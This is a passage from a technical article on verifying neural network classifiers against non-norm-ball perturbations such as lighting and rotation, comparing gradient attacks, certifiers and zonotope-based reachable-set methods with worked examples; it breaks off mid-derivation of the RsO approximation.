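# Verifying neural network classifiers against changes that no norm ball describes: reachable sets, gradient attacks and certifiers compared

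## What is being verified, and which changes a norm ball leaves out

Neural network verification aims to prove mathematically that a trained network makes no errors anywhere in a region of inputs, usually an infinite one, whereas testing counts errors on a finite number of inputs. Most of this work concerns classifiers, networks that sort inputs into a fixed number of classes. It most often addresses robustness, which requires that a small change to the input not change the class. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) credits a 2014 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues with the first observation that neural networks can lack this robustness.

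Someone has to choose the region of inputs to verify. The usual choice lets the value of each pixel in an image change slightly and independently of the others, which describes random noise fairly well but changes in lighting or camera angle poorly.

### The robustness question

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and computes one score for each class. Its predicted label is the class with the highest score. Suppose a photograph of a stop sign scores 4.1 for "stop" and 2.6 for "yield". The difference, 1.5, is the margin of the correct class over that rival. In general, for a correct class y and a rival class k,

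m_k(x) = f_y(x) − f_k(x),

where f_y(x) and f_k(x) are the two scores. If the margin is positive against every rival, the classifier is right. A negative margin against any one of them means misclassification.

The perturbation set S of an input contains all the changed versions of it that the classifier should label the same way. The classifier is robust on S if it gives every point of S the same label as the input. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, tests this by finding the smallest value of the margin m_k(x) on S for each rival class k. If all these minima are positive, the classifier is robust on S. *SoK* takes S to be a norm ball, but the same definition applies to other sets. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, allows an arbitrary "perturbation domain" and mentions the norm ball only as the common case.

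### Counterexample, proof or neither

An attempt to answer the question can end in a counterexample (a point of S that the classifier gets wrong), in a proof that S contains none, or in neither, which leaves the case undecided. The field's annual competition uses the same division in its scoring. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

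Attacks search for counterexamples. Projected gradient descent (PGD), one of the strongest attacks, starts from a point in S and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the margin falls fastest. If a step leaves S, PGD moves back to the nearest point in S. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. If the attack finds none, the case stays undecided, because the search may have missed one.

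A certifier is a program that tries to prove that S contains no counterexample. It is sound if it never proves a false statement, and complete if it always decides, given enough time. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use a weaker notion of completeness, under which a verifier need only return "true" whenever the property is true. They point out that a plain attack is complete in this sense if every failed search is read as "true", since it would never reject a robust input, but it would not be sound.

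Most researchers keep soundness and give up completeness. Complete verification is NP-complete, which Li and colleagues identify as the obstacle to solving it for networks of common size. An incomplete certifier computes a lower bound on the margin, and that bound is sometimes too low to determine whether the property holds.

Reachable-set methods approach the question from the output side. The reachable set O is the set of all outputs that the network produces on S:

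O = { f(x) : x ∈ S }.

Computing O exactly is rarely practical, so Kopetzki and Günnemann (2020), in *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models*, approximate it with two sets. The over-approximation contains all of O and possibly other points, while the under-approximation lies inside O and may miss part of it. They compute the smallest margin on each set. If it is positive against every rival class on the over-approximation, the classifier is robust, because all the true outputs lie inside that set. If it is negative against some rival on the under-approximation, the network misclassifies at least one input in S. A negative margin on the over-approximation is inconclusive because it may belong to an output that no input produces. A positive margin on the under-approximation is also inconclusive, because that set may exclude the misclassified outputs.

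| Method | Counterexample | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Attack such as PGD | Yes, as a single input | No |
| Under-approximation of the reachable set | Shows that one exists | No |
| Over-approximation, or another sound but incomplete certifier | No | Yes, if the bounds are tight enough |
| Sound and complete certifier | Yes, if time allows | Yes, if time allows |

Every proof of this kind treats the network as a mathematical function on exact real numbers. A deployed network computes with rounded numbers, and the order in which a processor adds them can change the result, so the proof may not hold for the deployed network. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular order or precision of arithmetic, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

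### The norm ball and its limits

A norm expresses the size of a change as one number, and a norm ball is the set of all inputs within distance ε of the original. In the L∞ norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any single feature. The L∞ ball around an input c is therefore

{ x : |x_j − c_j| ≤ ε for every feature j }.

In an L∞ ball, each pixel may change by up to ε, independently of its neighbours. With two features, this ball is a square. The L2 norm, which is straight-line distance, gives a disc, and the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, gives a diamond. The L∞ ball was still the typical choice in 2025, according to *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025). Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, warn that a proof over a tiny ball may not reflect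 real robustness, while a very large ball includes images so different from the original that another label would be reasonable.

A norm ball suits an adversary who can change each pixel separately, but it is a poor fit for lighting changes. Albarghouthi requires a classifier to keep its label when an image becomes slightly brighter or darker, and writes this as |x − c| ≤ 0.1 for each pixel, which defines an L∞ ball. That ball contains every uniform brightening by up to 0.1, but it also contains images in which one pixel brightens while the next one darkens. A classifier might handle every uniform brightening correctly and still fail on one of these mixed images.

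Blur, haze and contrast changes are typically not small in these norms, as *DeepCert* (2021) notes, so a small ball leaves them out. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) argue that a ball large enough to contain a change of viewpoint ignores the constraints that define the change, and that the resulting bounds are too loose to prove robustness.

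Such changes are common in camera images. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) studied an Airbus prototype that recognises aircraft, vehicles and people from a taxiing plane. They observe that engineers can reduce some of the camera sensor's noise, but that weather, time of day and scenery vary more or less without limit. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects verification to become a likely means of compliance for such systems. Cars have a similar problem with viewpoint, since their cameras capture the same traffic sign from many distances and angles.

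### Four other kinds of set

The smallest change from the L∞ ball is a box, which gives each feature its own range. A box is the natural choice when features have different units. The long-standing benchmark ACAS Xu consists of small networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions, with inputs such as distance, speed and angle. Albarghouthi describes a property that covers every situation in which the intruding aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and flies at a speed of 60 or less, while the network's own aircraft flies at 1,145 or more. Using the same ε for feet and angles would make no sense. Kopetzki and Günnemann also use boxes on ordinary classification data. They take the widths from the main directions of variation in the data set, then scale the box to the volume of the L∞ ball, so that the two sets differ in shape but not in size.

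In a box the features still move independently. In a coupled set they move together. Elboher and colleagues define a brightness change as the addition of one number b, with |b| ≤ β, to all pixels of the image. However many pixels there are, the resulting set is a straight line segment, because b alone determines the image. Their contrast change is another segment. It multiplies each pixel's distance from a fixed mean brightness μ by a common factor s:

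x = μ + s(c − μ), with |s − 1| ≤ γ.

The name of a change does not determine the set of images to verify, though. *VerifIoU* (2024), which deals with object detection in runway images, models contrast by multiplying the pixel values directly, without reference to a mean.

Zonotopes can describe these segments and much else. A zonotope is the set of all points

x = c + Σ βᵢgᵢ, with every βᵢ in [−1, 1].

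The vector c is the centre and the fixed vectors gᵢ are the generators. The coefficients βᵢ vary independently, but a single generator can act on many features, which couples them. Albarghouthi gives a two-dimensional example, the parallelogram (2 + β₁, 3 + β₁ + β₂), with centre (2, 3) and generators (1, 1) and (0, 1). The second coordinate reaches 5 when both coefficients are 1, but it can be at most 3 when the first coordinate is at its minimum of 1. A box with the same ranges would not capture this dependence between the coordinates.

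The L∞ ball is a zonotope with one generator of length ε along each feature. If the lengths differ, the zonotope is a box. Zonotopes are useful partly for computational reasons, because the linear step in each layer of a network maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope.

Now take an image of n pixels whose brightness may shift by up to ε, while each pixel also carries a little noise of its own, up to δ. Kopetzki and Günnemann write the generators of this set as [δI, ε·1]. The identity matrix I supplies n generators, each of which moves one pixel by δ. The all-ones vector 1 supplies one more, which moves every pixel by ε. Pixel j then has the value

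x_j = c_j + δβ_j + εβ_{n+1}.

A brightness shift b and noise η_j correspond to the coefficients β_{n+1} = b/ε and β_j = η_j/δ. These all lie in [−1, 1] exactly when |b| ≤ ε and every |η_j| ≤ δ, so the zonotope contains the intended images and no others, ignoring the limits of the pixel scale.

The smallest L∞ ball around c that contains the zonotope has radius ε + δ, and it also contains many images outside the zonotope. Let ε be 0.1 and δ be 0.01. Two pixels that start out equal can then differ by at most 0.02 in the zonotope, compared with 0.22 in the ball. The zonotope fills about 17% of the ball's area for a two-pixel image, and less than one part in 10^800 of its volume for a standard 784-pixel handwritten-digit image.

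Other changes, such as rotation, trace a curve in pixel space. When an image rotates, each pixel takes its new value from a different place in the original, usually by interpolation between neighbouring pixels, and that place may cross several edges as the angle grows. Durand and colleagues follow one pixel of a traffic-sign image whose value goes from black to white to grey as the camera turns by ten degrees. They define the perturbation set as all the images produced when a few parameters vary over given intervals. Rotation may have only one parameter, the angle, but its set is not a line segment, because the midpoint between an upright digit and a tilted one is a double exposure of the two, not a digit at half the tilt.

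A zonotope contains the straight line between any two of its points, so one that contains all the rotated versions of an image also contains blends of them. It can only enclose the curve that the rotated images form, so it includes extra images before the network has computed anything. The usual remedy is to split the parameter range into pieces and enclose each piece separately. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) splits the range of angles and puts a box around each part, for rotations of up to 2° either way combined with small changes in contrast and brightness.

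Some changes have no known formula, so the perturbation set has to come from another model or from collected examples. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of each kind. In one, a generative model takes a handwritten digit and a code for a distortion, here a shear, and produces an image of the distorted digit. The perturbation set consists of all the images the model produces from codes in a ball. This ball is in code space, and the resulting set of images can have almost any shape in pixel space. A proof covers only the shears the model can produce, which may not be all the shears that occur.

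The safeNLP benchmark, also part of the competition, starts from sentences, such as a user's question about whether a chatbot is human. It creates variants by altering characters and words and by using a language model to rephrase whole sentences. It then converts each variant into a list of 30 numbers, called an embedding, and draws the smallest box around all the variants of one sentence. The classifier has to give every point in the box the same label. The box also contains points that correspond to no sentence, and a paraphrase that was not generated may fall outside it.

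## Theory: why attacks and norm-ball certifiers can miss other changes

A small norm ball leaves out large changes in lighting, and a ball big enough to contain them also contains many other images, so the result for either ball can be misleading about lighting. This happens even for a classifier with a linear margin, where loose bounds cannot be the cause because the worst case is easy to calculate exactly.

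### Two failures of norm-ball certificates

Take an image c with 784 pixels, and let the margin of the correct class over its only rival be

m(x) = 1 + Σ wⱼ(xⱼ − cⱼ).

The margin is 1 at the original image, and it rises by the weight wⱼ when pixel j brightens by one unit. We ignore the limits of the pixel scale for now. The worst-case drop of a perturbation set is the largest drop in the margin anywhere on the set. The classifier is robust on the set if this drop is below 1.

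In an L∞ ball of radius r, the worst image darkens every pixel with a positive weight by r and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by r. The change to pixel j lowers the margin by r|wⱼ|, so the margin falls by r‖w‖₁ in total, where ‖w‖₁ = Σ|wⱼ|.

Now take the coupled set from the previous section, in which pixel j changes by b + ηⱼ. The brightness shift b is at most ε in size and each noise term ηⱼ is at most δ. The margin changes by

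Σ wⱼ(b + ηⱼ) = b Σwⱼ + Σ wⱼηⱼ.

Since b and the noise terms vary independently, both parts can reach their minimum in the same image. These minima are −ε|Σwⱼ| and −δ‖w‖₁, so the cost of the coupled set is

δ‖w‖₁ + ε|Σwⱼ|.

In general, each generator gᵢ of a zonotope lowers the smallest margin by |Σⱼ wⱼgᵢⱼ|. Kopetzki and Günnemann use the same rule on the output side, computing the smallest margin on a zonotope as the margin at its centre minus one absolute value per generator.

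A brightness shift changes the output in proportion to the sum of the weights, so positive and negative weights cancel. They don't cancel in the bound for the ball, which uses the sum of their absolute values. The smallest ball that contains the coupled set has radius ε + δ, so its bound overstates the worst-case change in output by ε(‖w‖₁ − |Σwⱼ|).

We can compare two classifiers under a brightness shift of up to 0.2 and noise of up to 0.01. The balanced classifier has 392 weights of +0.01 and 392 of −0.01. The one-sided classifier has 784 weights, all +0.01.

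| | Balanced | One-sided |
|---|---|---|
| ‖w‖₁ | 7.84 | 7.84 |
| Σwⱼ | 0 | 7.84 |
| Cost of the ball of radius 0.1 | 0.784 | 0.784 |
| Cost of the enclosing ball, radius 0.21 | 1.646 | 1.646 |
| Cost of the coupled set | 0.078 | 1.646 |

A certifier can prove the one-sided classifier robust on the ball of radius 0.1. But darkening every pixel by 0.2 lowers the margin by 1.568, from 1 to −0.568, and flips the label. The proof is still correct because the darkened image lies outside the ball, so a better certifier for the same ball would not detect this failure.

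The balanced classifier has the opposite problem. Uniform shifts don't change its margin, and the noise reduces it by only 0.078, so the classifier is easily robust on the coupled set. But the enclosing ball contains real counterexamples, such as the image in which half the pixels darken by 0.21 and the other half brighten by 0.21. A sound certifier has to reject this ball, and a complete one would return such an image. The rejection is correct for the ball, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the classifier is vulnerable to lighting changes.

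The largest radius a certifier can prove for either classifier is 1/7.84, or about 0.128. They are therefore equally robust by certified radius, although one tolerates a brightness shift of any size and the other can fail at a shift just above 0.128.

Exact balance is an extreme case, but weights can come close to it without special design. If a coin toss decided the sign of each weight, the sum would typically be around 0.28 in size, and changes in the coupled set would lower the score by at most about 0.13. For the one-sided classifier, using the enclosing ball loses no precision. The arithmetic shows that both failures can happen, but not how often they happen in trained networks.

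There is some evidence on the small-ball failure in trained networks. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) tested a classifier of handwritten digits that was adversarially trained, meaning trained on attacked images, in this case from an L∞ ball. It labelled 98.65% of unmodified test images correctly. Under the worst combination found of rotations up to 30° and shifts up to 3 pixels, its accuracy fell to 1.20%, compared with 26.02% for an ordinarily trained network. On small colour photographs, the L∞-trained network did slightly better than the ordinary one, at 6.02% against 2.80%. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found a similarly small benefit in a larger network, Inception v3. Under the worst rotation, shift and rescaling found, the adversarially trained version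 kept 30.6% accuracy and the ordinary version 28.2%. The adversarially trained networks carried no certificates, but the results suggest that resistance to pixel attacks transfers poorly to movements of the whole image.

An L∞ ball large enough to cover rotation is useless for verification. If one pixel at the edge of a digit goes from black (0) to white (1) as the digit turns, the smallest ball around the upright digit that contains the turned one has radius 1. Because pixel values lie between 0 and 1, that ball contains every possible image, including images of every other digit, so only a classifier that gives every image the same label could pass.

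### How PGD searches, and how it fails

In symbols, a PGD step of size α from the current image xₜ leads to

z = xₜ − α∇m(xₜ),

which projection then returns to the nearest point of the perturbation set. For an L∞ ball the projection is trivial, because the program only has to clip each pixel to within ε of its original value.

When the real concern is lighting, running PGD on a norm ball fails in the same two ways as the certifier. It finds no adversarial example for the one-sided classifier in the ball of radius 0.1, because none exists there. For the balanced classifier and the ball of radius 0.21, it quickly finds one, but this is a mixed image that no change of lighting plus slight noise could produce.

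The obvious correction is to project onto the coupled set instead, as Kopetzki and Günnemann did at every step of their PGD attack. For a general zonotope the nearest point has no simple formula. The program has to minimise

‖c + Σ βᵢgᵢ − z‖²

over all coefficients βᵢ between −1 and 1. This is an optimisation problem in its own right, with one unknown per generator (785 in the running example), and it comes up again after every step. It is a well-behaved convex problem, so the objection concerns cost and not feasibility. Some sets also allow a shortcut. For brightness alone, the projection averages the pixel changes and clips the average to the range from −ε to ε. With noise added, a search over the single number b is enough.

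A less obvious error is to change the projection but not the step. PGD code for L∞ balls commonly uses only the sign of each gradient component, so every pixel moves by the full α. Suppose 300 pixels have weight +0.03 and the other 484 have weight −0.01. The weights sum to 4.16, so the attack should darken the image to lower the margin. The signed step darkens 300 pixels and brightens 484, an average change of about +0.23α. Projected onto the line of uniform brightness shifts, this becomes a brightening, and the margin rises. The attack continues to the brightest allowed image and finds no counterexample, even if the classifier misclassifies dark ones. A step based on the true gradient would have darkened the image.

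When a change has only a few parameters, PGD can adjust those parameters instead of the pixels. Engstrom and colleagues did this for rotation and translation. They wrote the transformation as a differentiable function of the angle and the two shifts, so they could compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each. The loss, a measure of error, rises as the classifier loses confidence in the correct label. Each search started at a random point and took 200 steps, each 1% of the parameter range.

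They compared this with two cruder methods. One drew ten transformations at random and kept the worst. The other tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, a total of 775 transformations. The test sets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The table gives the accuracy of the ordinarily trained networks under each attack. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

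| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified images | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| Gradient search | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of ten random tries | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid search | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

On CIFAR-10, the gradient search gave the network an accuracy under attack of 62.69%, but the true figure was at most 2.80%. Ten random guesses came much closer to the true figure with a small fraction of the computation.

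When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift for sample images, they found many low local peaks, where a gradient search stops because every small step lowers the loss. MNIST had fewer peaks but large flat areas, which give the search no direction to follow. The angles that fooled a network often fell into several separate ranges. For a sizeable share of images, at least a fifth of the grid points caused an error, which helps explain why random guessing did so well. If a fifth of all allowed transformations fool the network, ten random draws will include at least one that does 89% of the time.

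By contrast, earlier researchers had found that gradient searches within pixel-space norm balls end at similar losses wherever they start. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the small number of parameters is what hinders gradient search. That would make sense, since a search over thousands of pixels has many more directions out of a poor point than a search over three numbers.

Part of the gap arises because the attack, as described, searches from only one random start. If it restarted ten times and kept the worst image it found, it could do no worse than its ten starting points, so it should at least match random guessing. More restarts would narrow the gap to the grid, but little of that improvement would come from the gradient.

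These 2017 results come from networks that are small by current standards, but later work supports them. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, attacked one of their CIFAR-10 networks with both methods. Its accuracy was 88.84% under the gradient attack and 64.26% under grid search. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 65.01% and 33.40%. They had trained these networks against the same kind of gradient attack, which may have made the attack look especially weak. Though a poor test, the attack was still useful for generating training examples, at least for networks also trained with a penalty for changing their output under the transformation. With one such penalty, CIFAR-10 accuracy under grid search was 77.80% after training on the gradient attack's examples and 75.90% after training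 on the worst of ten random transformations. Without a penalty, training on the random transformations did better, with 68.14% accuracy compared with 64.26% for the gradient attack's examples.

The grid misses some counterexamples too. When Yang and colleagues refined theirs from 775 to 7,500 points, accuracy on three CIFAR-10 networks fell by a further 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points. A grid also grows quickly with the number of parameters. A camera's position and orientation take six numbers to describe, so a grid with 31 values for each would need about 890 million images.

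Wang and colleagues offer an alternative to both gradients and grids. Their program, GeoRobust, divides the box of parameters into thirds, runs the network at the centre of each piece, and divides further wherever the margin could still be lower. It also keeps returning to the largest unexplored pieces, so it cannot stay stuck at a local minimum. They tested it on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network with 74% accuracy on unmodified images, combining rotations of up to 20° with shifts and rescaling. Accuracy fell to 46% under GeoRobust, 46% under grid search and 49% under random sampling. The experiment shows that global search works, but they did not run PGD or any other gradient attack.

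PGD can also miss counterexamples in norm balls, though to a lesser degree. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) found more counterexamples with a complete verifier than with a strong gradient attack. The verification competition has also used networks with planted counterexamples that PGD misses.

### Turning a zonotope back into a ball

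A defender of the standard tools has a good reply to much of this. The coupled set is not a ball in pixel space, but its coefficients do form one. Put the generators side by side as the columns of a matrix G, so that every image in the zonotope is

x = c + Gβ, with every βᵢ in [−1, 1].

The allowed values of β form an L∞ ball of radius 1 around zero. If f is the original network, define a new one by

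h(β) = f(c + Gβ).

Then f is robust on the zonotope exactly when h is robust on the ball. An ordinary norm-ball certifier can work on h, and the construction adds almost nothing to the network. If the first layer of f computes Wx + a, the first layer of h computes

W(c + Gβ) + a = (WG)β + (Wc + a),

which is a linear layer with new weights WG and a new constant term.

In the running example, the margin becomes

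1 + δ Σ wⱼβⱼ + ε(Σwⱼ)β₇₈₅,

where β₇₈₅ is the brightness coefficient. Its weights are δwⱼ for the noise and εΣwⱼ for the brightness. The cost of an L∞ ball of radius 1 is the sum of the absolute weights, which is δ‖w‖₁ + ε|Σwⱼ| again. The certifier that had to reject the balanced classifier on the enclosing ball now returns a cost of 0.078 and a proof.

The simplest certifiers track only one interval for each number, so their results depend on the order of calculation. If such a certifier treats c + Gβ as a separate layer, it computes an interval for each pixel, loses the dependence between pixels, and ends up bounding the network over the whole enclosing ball. Merging G into the first layer avoids this. Certifiers that carry linear bounds in terms of the inputs preserve the dependence with or without merging.

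The same substitution fixes PGD. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to β is Gᵀ∇m, so the gradient for the brightness coefficient is ε times the sum of all the pixel gradients, in which positive and negative values cancel. After each step, the program clips every coefficient to the interval from −1 to 1, which removes the projection problem. The sign error in the earlier example also disappears, because PGD now uses the sign of the sum.

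The limits of the pixel scale, ignored so far, fit into the same framework. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, write a change of contrast and brightness that stops at black and white as

min(max((1 + s)c + b, 0), 1) = ReLU((1 + s)c + b) − ReLU((1 + s)c + b − 1),

where ReLU(t) = max(t, 0) is the function that most networks of this kind already apply between their linear layers. The clipped change is one more ordinary layer in front of the classifier, with the contrast parameter s and the brightness shift b as its inputs.

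They also measured how much the change of coordinates helps. For a six-layer CIFAR-10 network, they tested how far the hue, a colour's position on the colour wheel, could shift before a certifier could no longer guarantee the label. With one pixel range shared by the whole image, the average limit was 0.19°. A separate range for each pixel raised it to 1.7°. When the same certifier worked on the hue parameter through an added layer, the limit rose to 20.8°, and to 58° once they split the parameter range into pieces. Grid search found actual errors at 87° on average, so most of the network's apparent fragility came from how the set of changed images was described.

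Tjeng and colleagues can verify robustness exactly whenever the perturbation set is a union of polyhedra, which are sets bounded by flat faces. They translate a network of linear layers and ReLUs into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Each ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative gets one such variable to record which case applies. A zonotope qualifies because it is a single polyhedron. The hue change of Mohapatra and colleagues also qualifies because it traces a chain of straight segments in pixel space.

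This result concerns what a complete verifier can express and doesn't guarantee speed. Tjeng and colleagues report the exact accuracy of an MNIST classifier for an L∞ ball with ε = 0.1, where they found counterexamples for 4.38% of the test images and proved the rest robust. They verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, but most experiments had a time limit of 1,200 seconds per input, and an input that runs out of time stays undecided.

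### The limits that remain

For zonotopes, certifying the enclosing ball, attacking the wrong set and struggling with the projection are mistakes in how the methods are used, and a different choice of input variables corrects all three. This doesn't help someone who has only a proof for a small pixel-space ball, because no reformulation extends a proof to images outside the set it covers.

Taking gradient steps in the transformation's parameters does not make the loss easier to search. Engstrom and colleagues did this, and their gradient search still failed. Clipping the angle to its range does not remove a local peak either. Better searches find more counterexamples, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Mohapatra and colleagues illustrate this with a million angles spread over 90°. A classifier that is right at 30° and at 30.00009° could still be wrong at an angle between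 them.

A limit on how fast the margin can change would close such gaps. If the margin changes by at most L per degree and the grid points are h degrees apart, every angle is within h/2 of a grid point, so the margin can fall at most Lh/2 below the lowest value on the grid. However, a valid L is hard to find. GeoRobust estimates it from the steepest slope between the points it tried. The true slope may be steeper elsewhere, so its "verified" results are well-informed estimates, not proofs in the sense used here.

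*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) explains that bounding methods designed for norm balls do not readily support curved sets, such as the rotated versions of an image. An added layer can compute the rotated image from the angle, but a certifier then has to bound that layer. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if a certifier replaces each nonlinear step with linear bounds and certifies a whole set of images in a single pass, the proof also covers every blend of those images (their convex hull). This makes no difference for a zonotope, which already contains its blends. But blends from a wide range of rotations can look like a different class, and a classifier that sensibly assigns them to that class will fail the single-pass test even if it classifies every true rotation correctly. The certifier therefore needs to split the range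 of angles and use separate linear bounds for each piece.

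## Computing reachable sets with zonotopes

After enclosing a perturbation set in one or more zonotopes, a certifier propagates them through the network layer by layer. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, and then applies ReLU to each neuron. The last layer omits the ReLU and outputs the class scores. Zonotopes pass through the linear step exactly, so all the error in propagation comes from ReLU, and the methods below differ mainly in how they handle it.

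### The linear step

Suppose a layer computes Wx + a, and its inputs form the zonotope x = c + Gβ, where the columns of G are the generators and every coefficient βᵢ lies in [−1, 1]. Then

Wx + a = (Wc + a) + (WG)β.

An affine layer x ↦ Wx + a maps a zonotope with centre c and generators G to a zonotope with centre Wc + a and generators WG. The coefficients β stay the same, so each β gives one input and its matching output, and the computed set contains no extra points. The same formula covers convolutions because they are linear too.

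The program has to multiply W by the centre and by every generator. For a zonotope with q generators, this takes about as much computation as running the layer on q + 1 ordinary inputs. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, report that a layer with n inputs and m outputs needs on the order of mnq operations. The zonotope for a 784-pixel image with brightness and noise changes has 785 generators, which a graphics processor can handle in one matrix multiplication.

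A zonotope preserves dependences between neurons because the neurons share coefficients. For example, suppose a neuron receives the two coordinates of Albarghouthi's parallelogram (2 + β₁, 3 + β₁ + β₂) and subtracts the second from the first. The β₁ terms cancel, leaving −1 − β₂, which lies between −2 and 0. A certifier that stores one interval per coordinate has only the ranges [1, 3] and [1, 5], so it computes a range from −4 to 2. After ReLU, the zonotope bounds give an output of exactly 0, while the interval bounds allow outputs up to 2.

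### What ReLU does to a zonotope

Before applying ReLU, the program computes the range of each neuron's input over the zonotope. For neuron d the limits are

l_d = c_d − Σᵢ |g_{i,d}| and u_d = c_d + Σᵢ |g_{i,d}|,

where g_{i,d} is the component of generator i that belongs to neuron d. There are three cases:

- If u_d ≤ 0, the neuron always outputs 0. The program sets component d of the centre and of every generator to 0.
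- If l_d ≥ 0, ReLU changes nothing.
- If l_d < 0 < u_d, the neuron is unstable: ReLU changes some points and leaves others alone.

The first two cases are exact. The third is the problem, and Kopetzki and Günnemann illustrate it with a two-dimensional zonotope that has centre (6, 1) and generators (3, 0), (2, 3) and (0, 0.5). Its points are

v₁ = 6 + 3β₁ + 2β₂ and v₂ = 1 + 3β₂ + 0.5β₃.

The first coordinate ranges from 1 to 11, so ReLU does not change it. The second ranges from −2.5 to 4.5, so ReLU keeps the part of the zonotope above the horizontal axis and flattens the part below onto the axis.

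The resulting shape is not convex. It contains both (5, 4.5) and (1, 0), the image of the corner (1, −2.5). It does not contain their midpoint (3, 2.25), because at height 2.25 the first coordinate is never below 3.5. Every zonotope is convex, so a single zonotope that encloses the image must include (3, 2.25) and other points the layer never outputs.

### Enclosing the image in one zonotope

The cheapest approach accepts these extra points but tries to keep them few. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, enclose the graph of ReLU between two parallel lines. Let v be the input of an unstable neuron with range [l, u], and let λ be the slope of the lines. For slopes up to u/(u − l), the lower line is λv and the upper line passes through the point (u, u). The area between them over the range is (1 − λ)u(u − l), which shrinks as λ grows. For steeper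 slopes the upper line has to pass through (l, 0) instead, and the area becomes λ(−l)(u − l), which grows with λ. The best slope is therefore the one where the two cases meet:

λ = u/(u − l), with μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

With these values, ReLU(v) always lies between λv and λv + 2μ. The program replaces the neuron's output by

λv + μ + μβ_new,

where β_new is a fresh coefficient in [−1, 1]. For every v, some value of β_new gives exactly ReLU(v), so the new zonotope contains every true output. It contains false ones as well, because β_new may take any value regardless of v.

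In the example, λ is 4.5/7, or about 0.643, and μ is about 0.804. The second coordinate becomes

1.446 + 1.929β₂ + 0.321β₃ + 0.804β₄,

which ranges from −1.61 to 4.5. The true outputs range from 0 to 4.5, so all the negative values are errors of the method, and the next layer has to deal with them as if they were real.

*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) describes a way to remove some of these errors. For each unstable neuron, it adds two conditions to the zonotope: the output is at least 0 and at least v. Both always hold for ReLU, so they exclude no true output. But the result is a constrained zonotope, and finding a neuron's range requires solving a linear program (an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints) instead of computing a sum of absolute values.

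Without the constraints, the method is fast enough for fairly large networks. Singh and colleagues built it into a verifier called DeepZ and tested it on the first 100 images of each test set. On a digit classifier with 88,500 hidden neurons, which they had trained to be easy to verify, DeepZ proved 97% of the images robust for an L∞ ball of radius 0.1, taking 133 seconds per image on average. They also wrote similar enclosures for the smooth activation functions sigmoid and tanh, and rounded all the arithmetic outward so that the proofs allow for rounding errors.

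Each unstable neuron adds a generator and some error, and larger perturbation sets make more neurons unstable. On a smaller network with 34,688 hidden neurons, the share of cases proved fell from 97% at radius 0.1 to 79% at 0.2 and 37% at 0.3, while the average time rose from 5 to 17 seconds. Some of this drop may come from real counterexamples in the larger balls, since a failed proof doesn't show whether a counterexample exists.

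### Splitting by quadrant: the outer approximation

Kopetzki and Günnemann avoid the bend in the image by cutting the zonotope where it crosses an axis. Each piece lies in one quadrant (a term they also use in higher dimensions), so every unstable neuron has a fixed sign there. Within a quadrant, ReLU is linear, setting the negative coordinates to 0 and keeping the others. The union of the pieces' images is the image of the whole zonotope.

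A zonotope cut along an axis is usually no longer a zonotope. *Constrained Feedforward Neural Network Training via Reachability Analysis* (2021) therefore uses constrained zonotopes, which can represent the cut pieces exactly, but a layer of n neurons then turns one constrained zonotope into a set of 2^n. Kopetzki and Günnemann keep ordinary zonotopes and approximate each piece from outside with the RsO method and from inside with the RsU method.

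RsO keeps the directions of the original generators but multiplies each generator by a factor αⱼ between 0 and 1 and shifts the centre to match. Kopetzki and Günnemann derive the factors geometrically. They start at an extreme corner of the zonotope, move the full length of one generator, and check whether they have left the quadrant. If so, they can shorten the generator.

The rule is easier to follow in terms of the coefficients. Take the piece where v_d ≥ 0 and a generator with g_{j,d} > 0. Every point in the piece satisfies

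βⱼ g_{j,d} ≥ −c_d − Σ_{i≠j} βᵢ g_{i,d}.

The other generators can raise v_d by at most the sum of their absolute components. If even that isn't enough to bring v_d up to 0 for some low value of βⱼ, no point in the piece uses that value. What remains is

βⱼ ≥ 1 − u_d/g_{j,d}.

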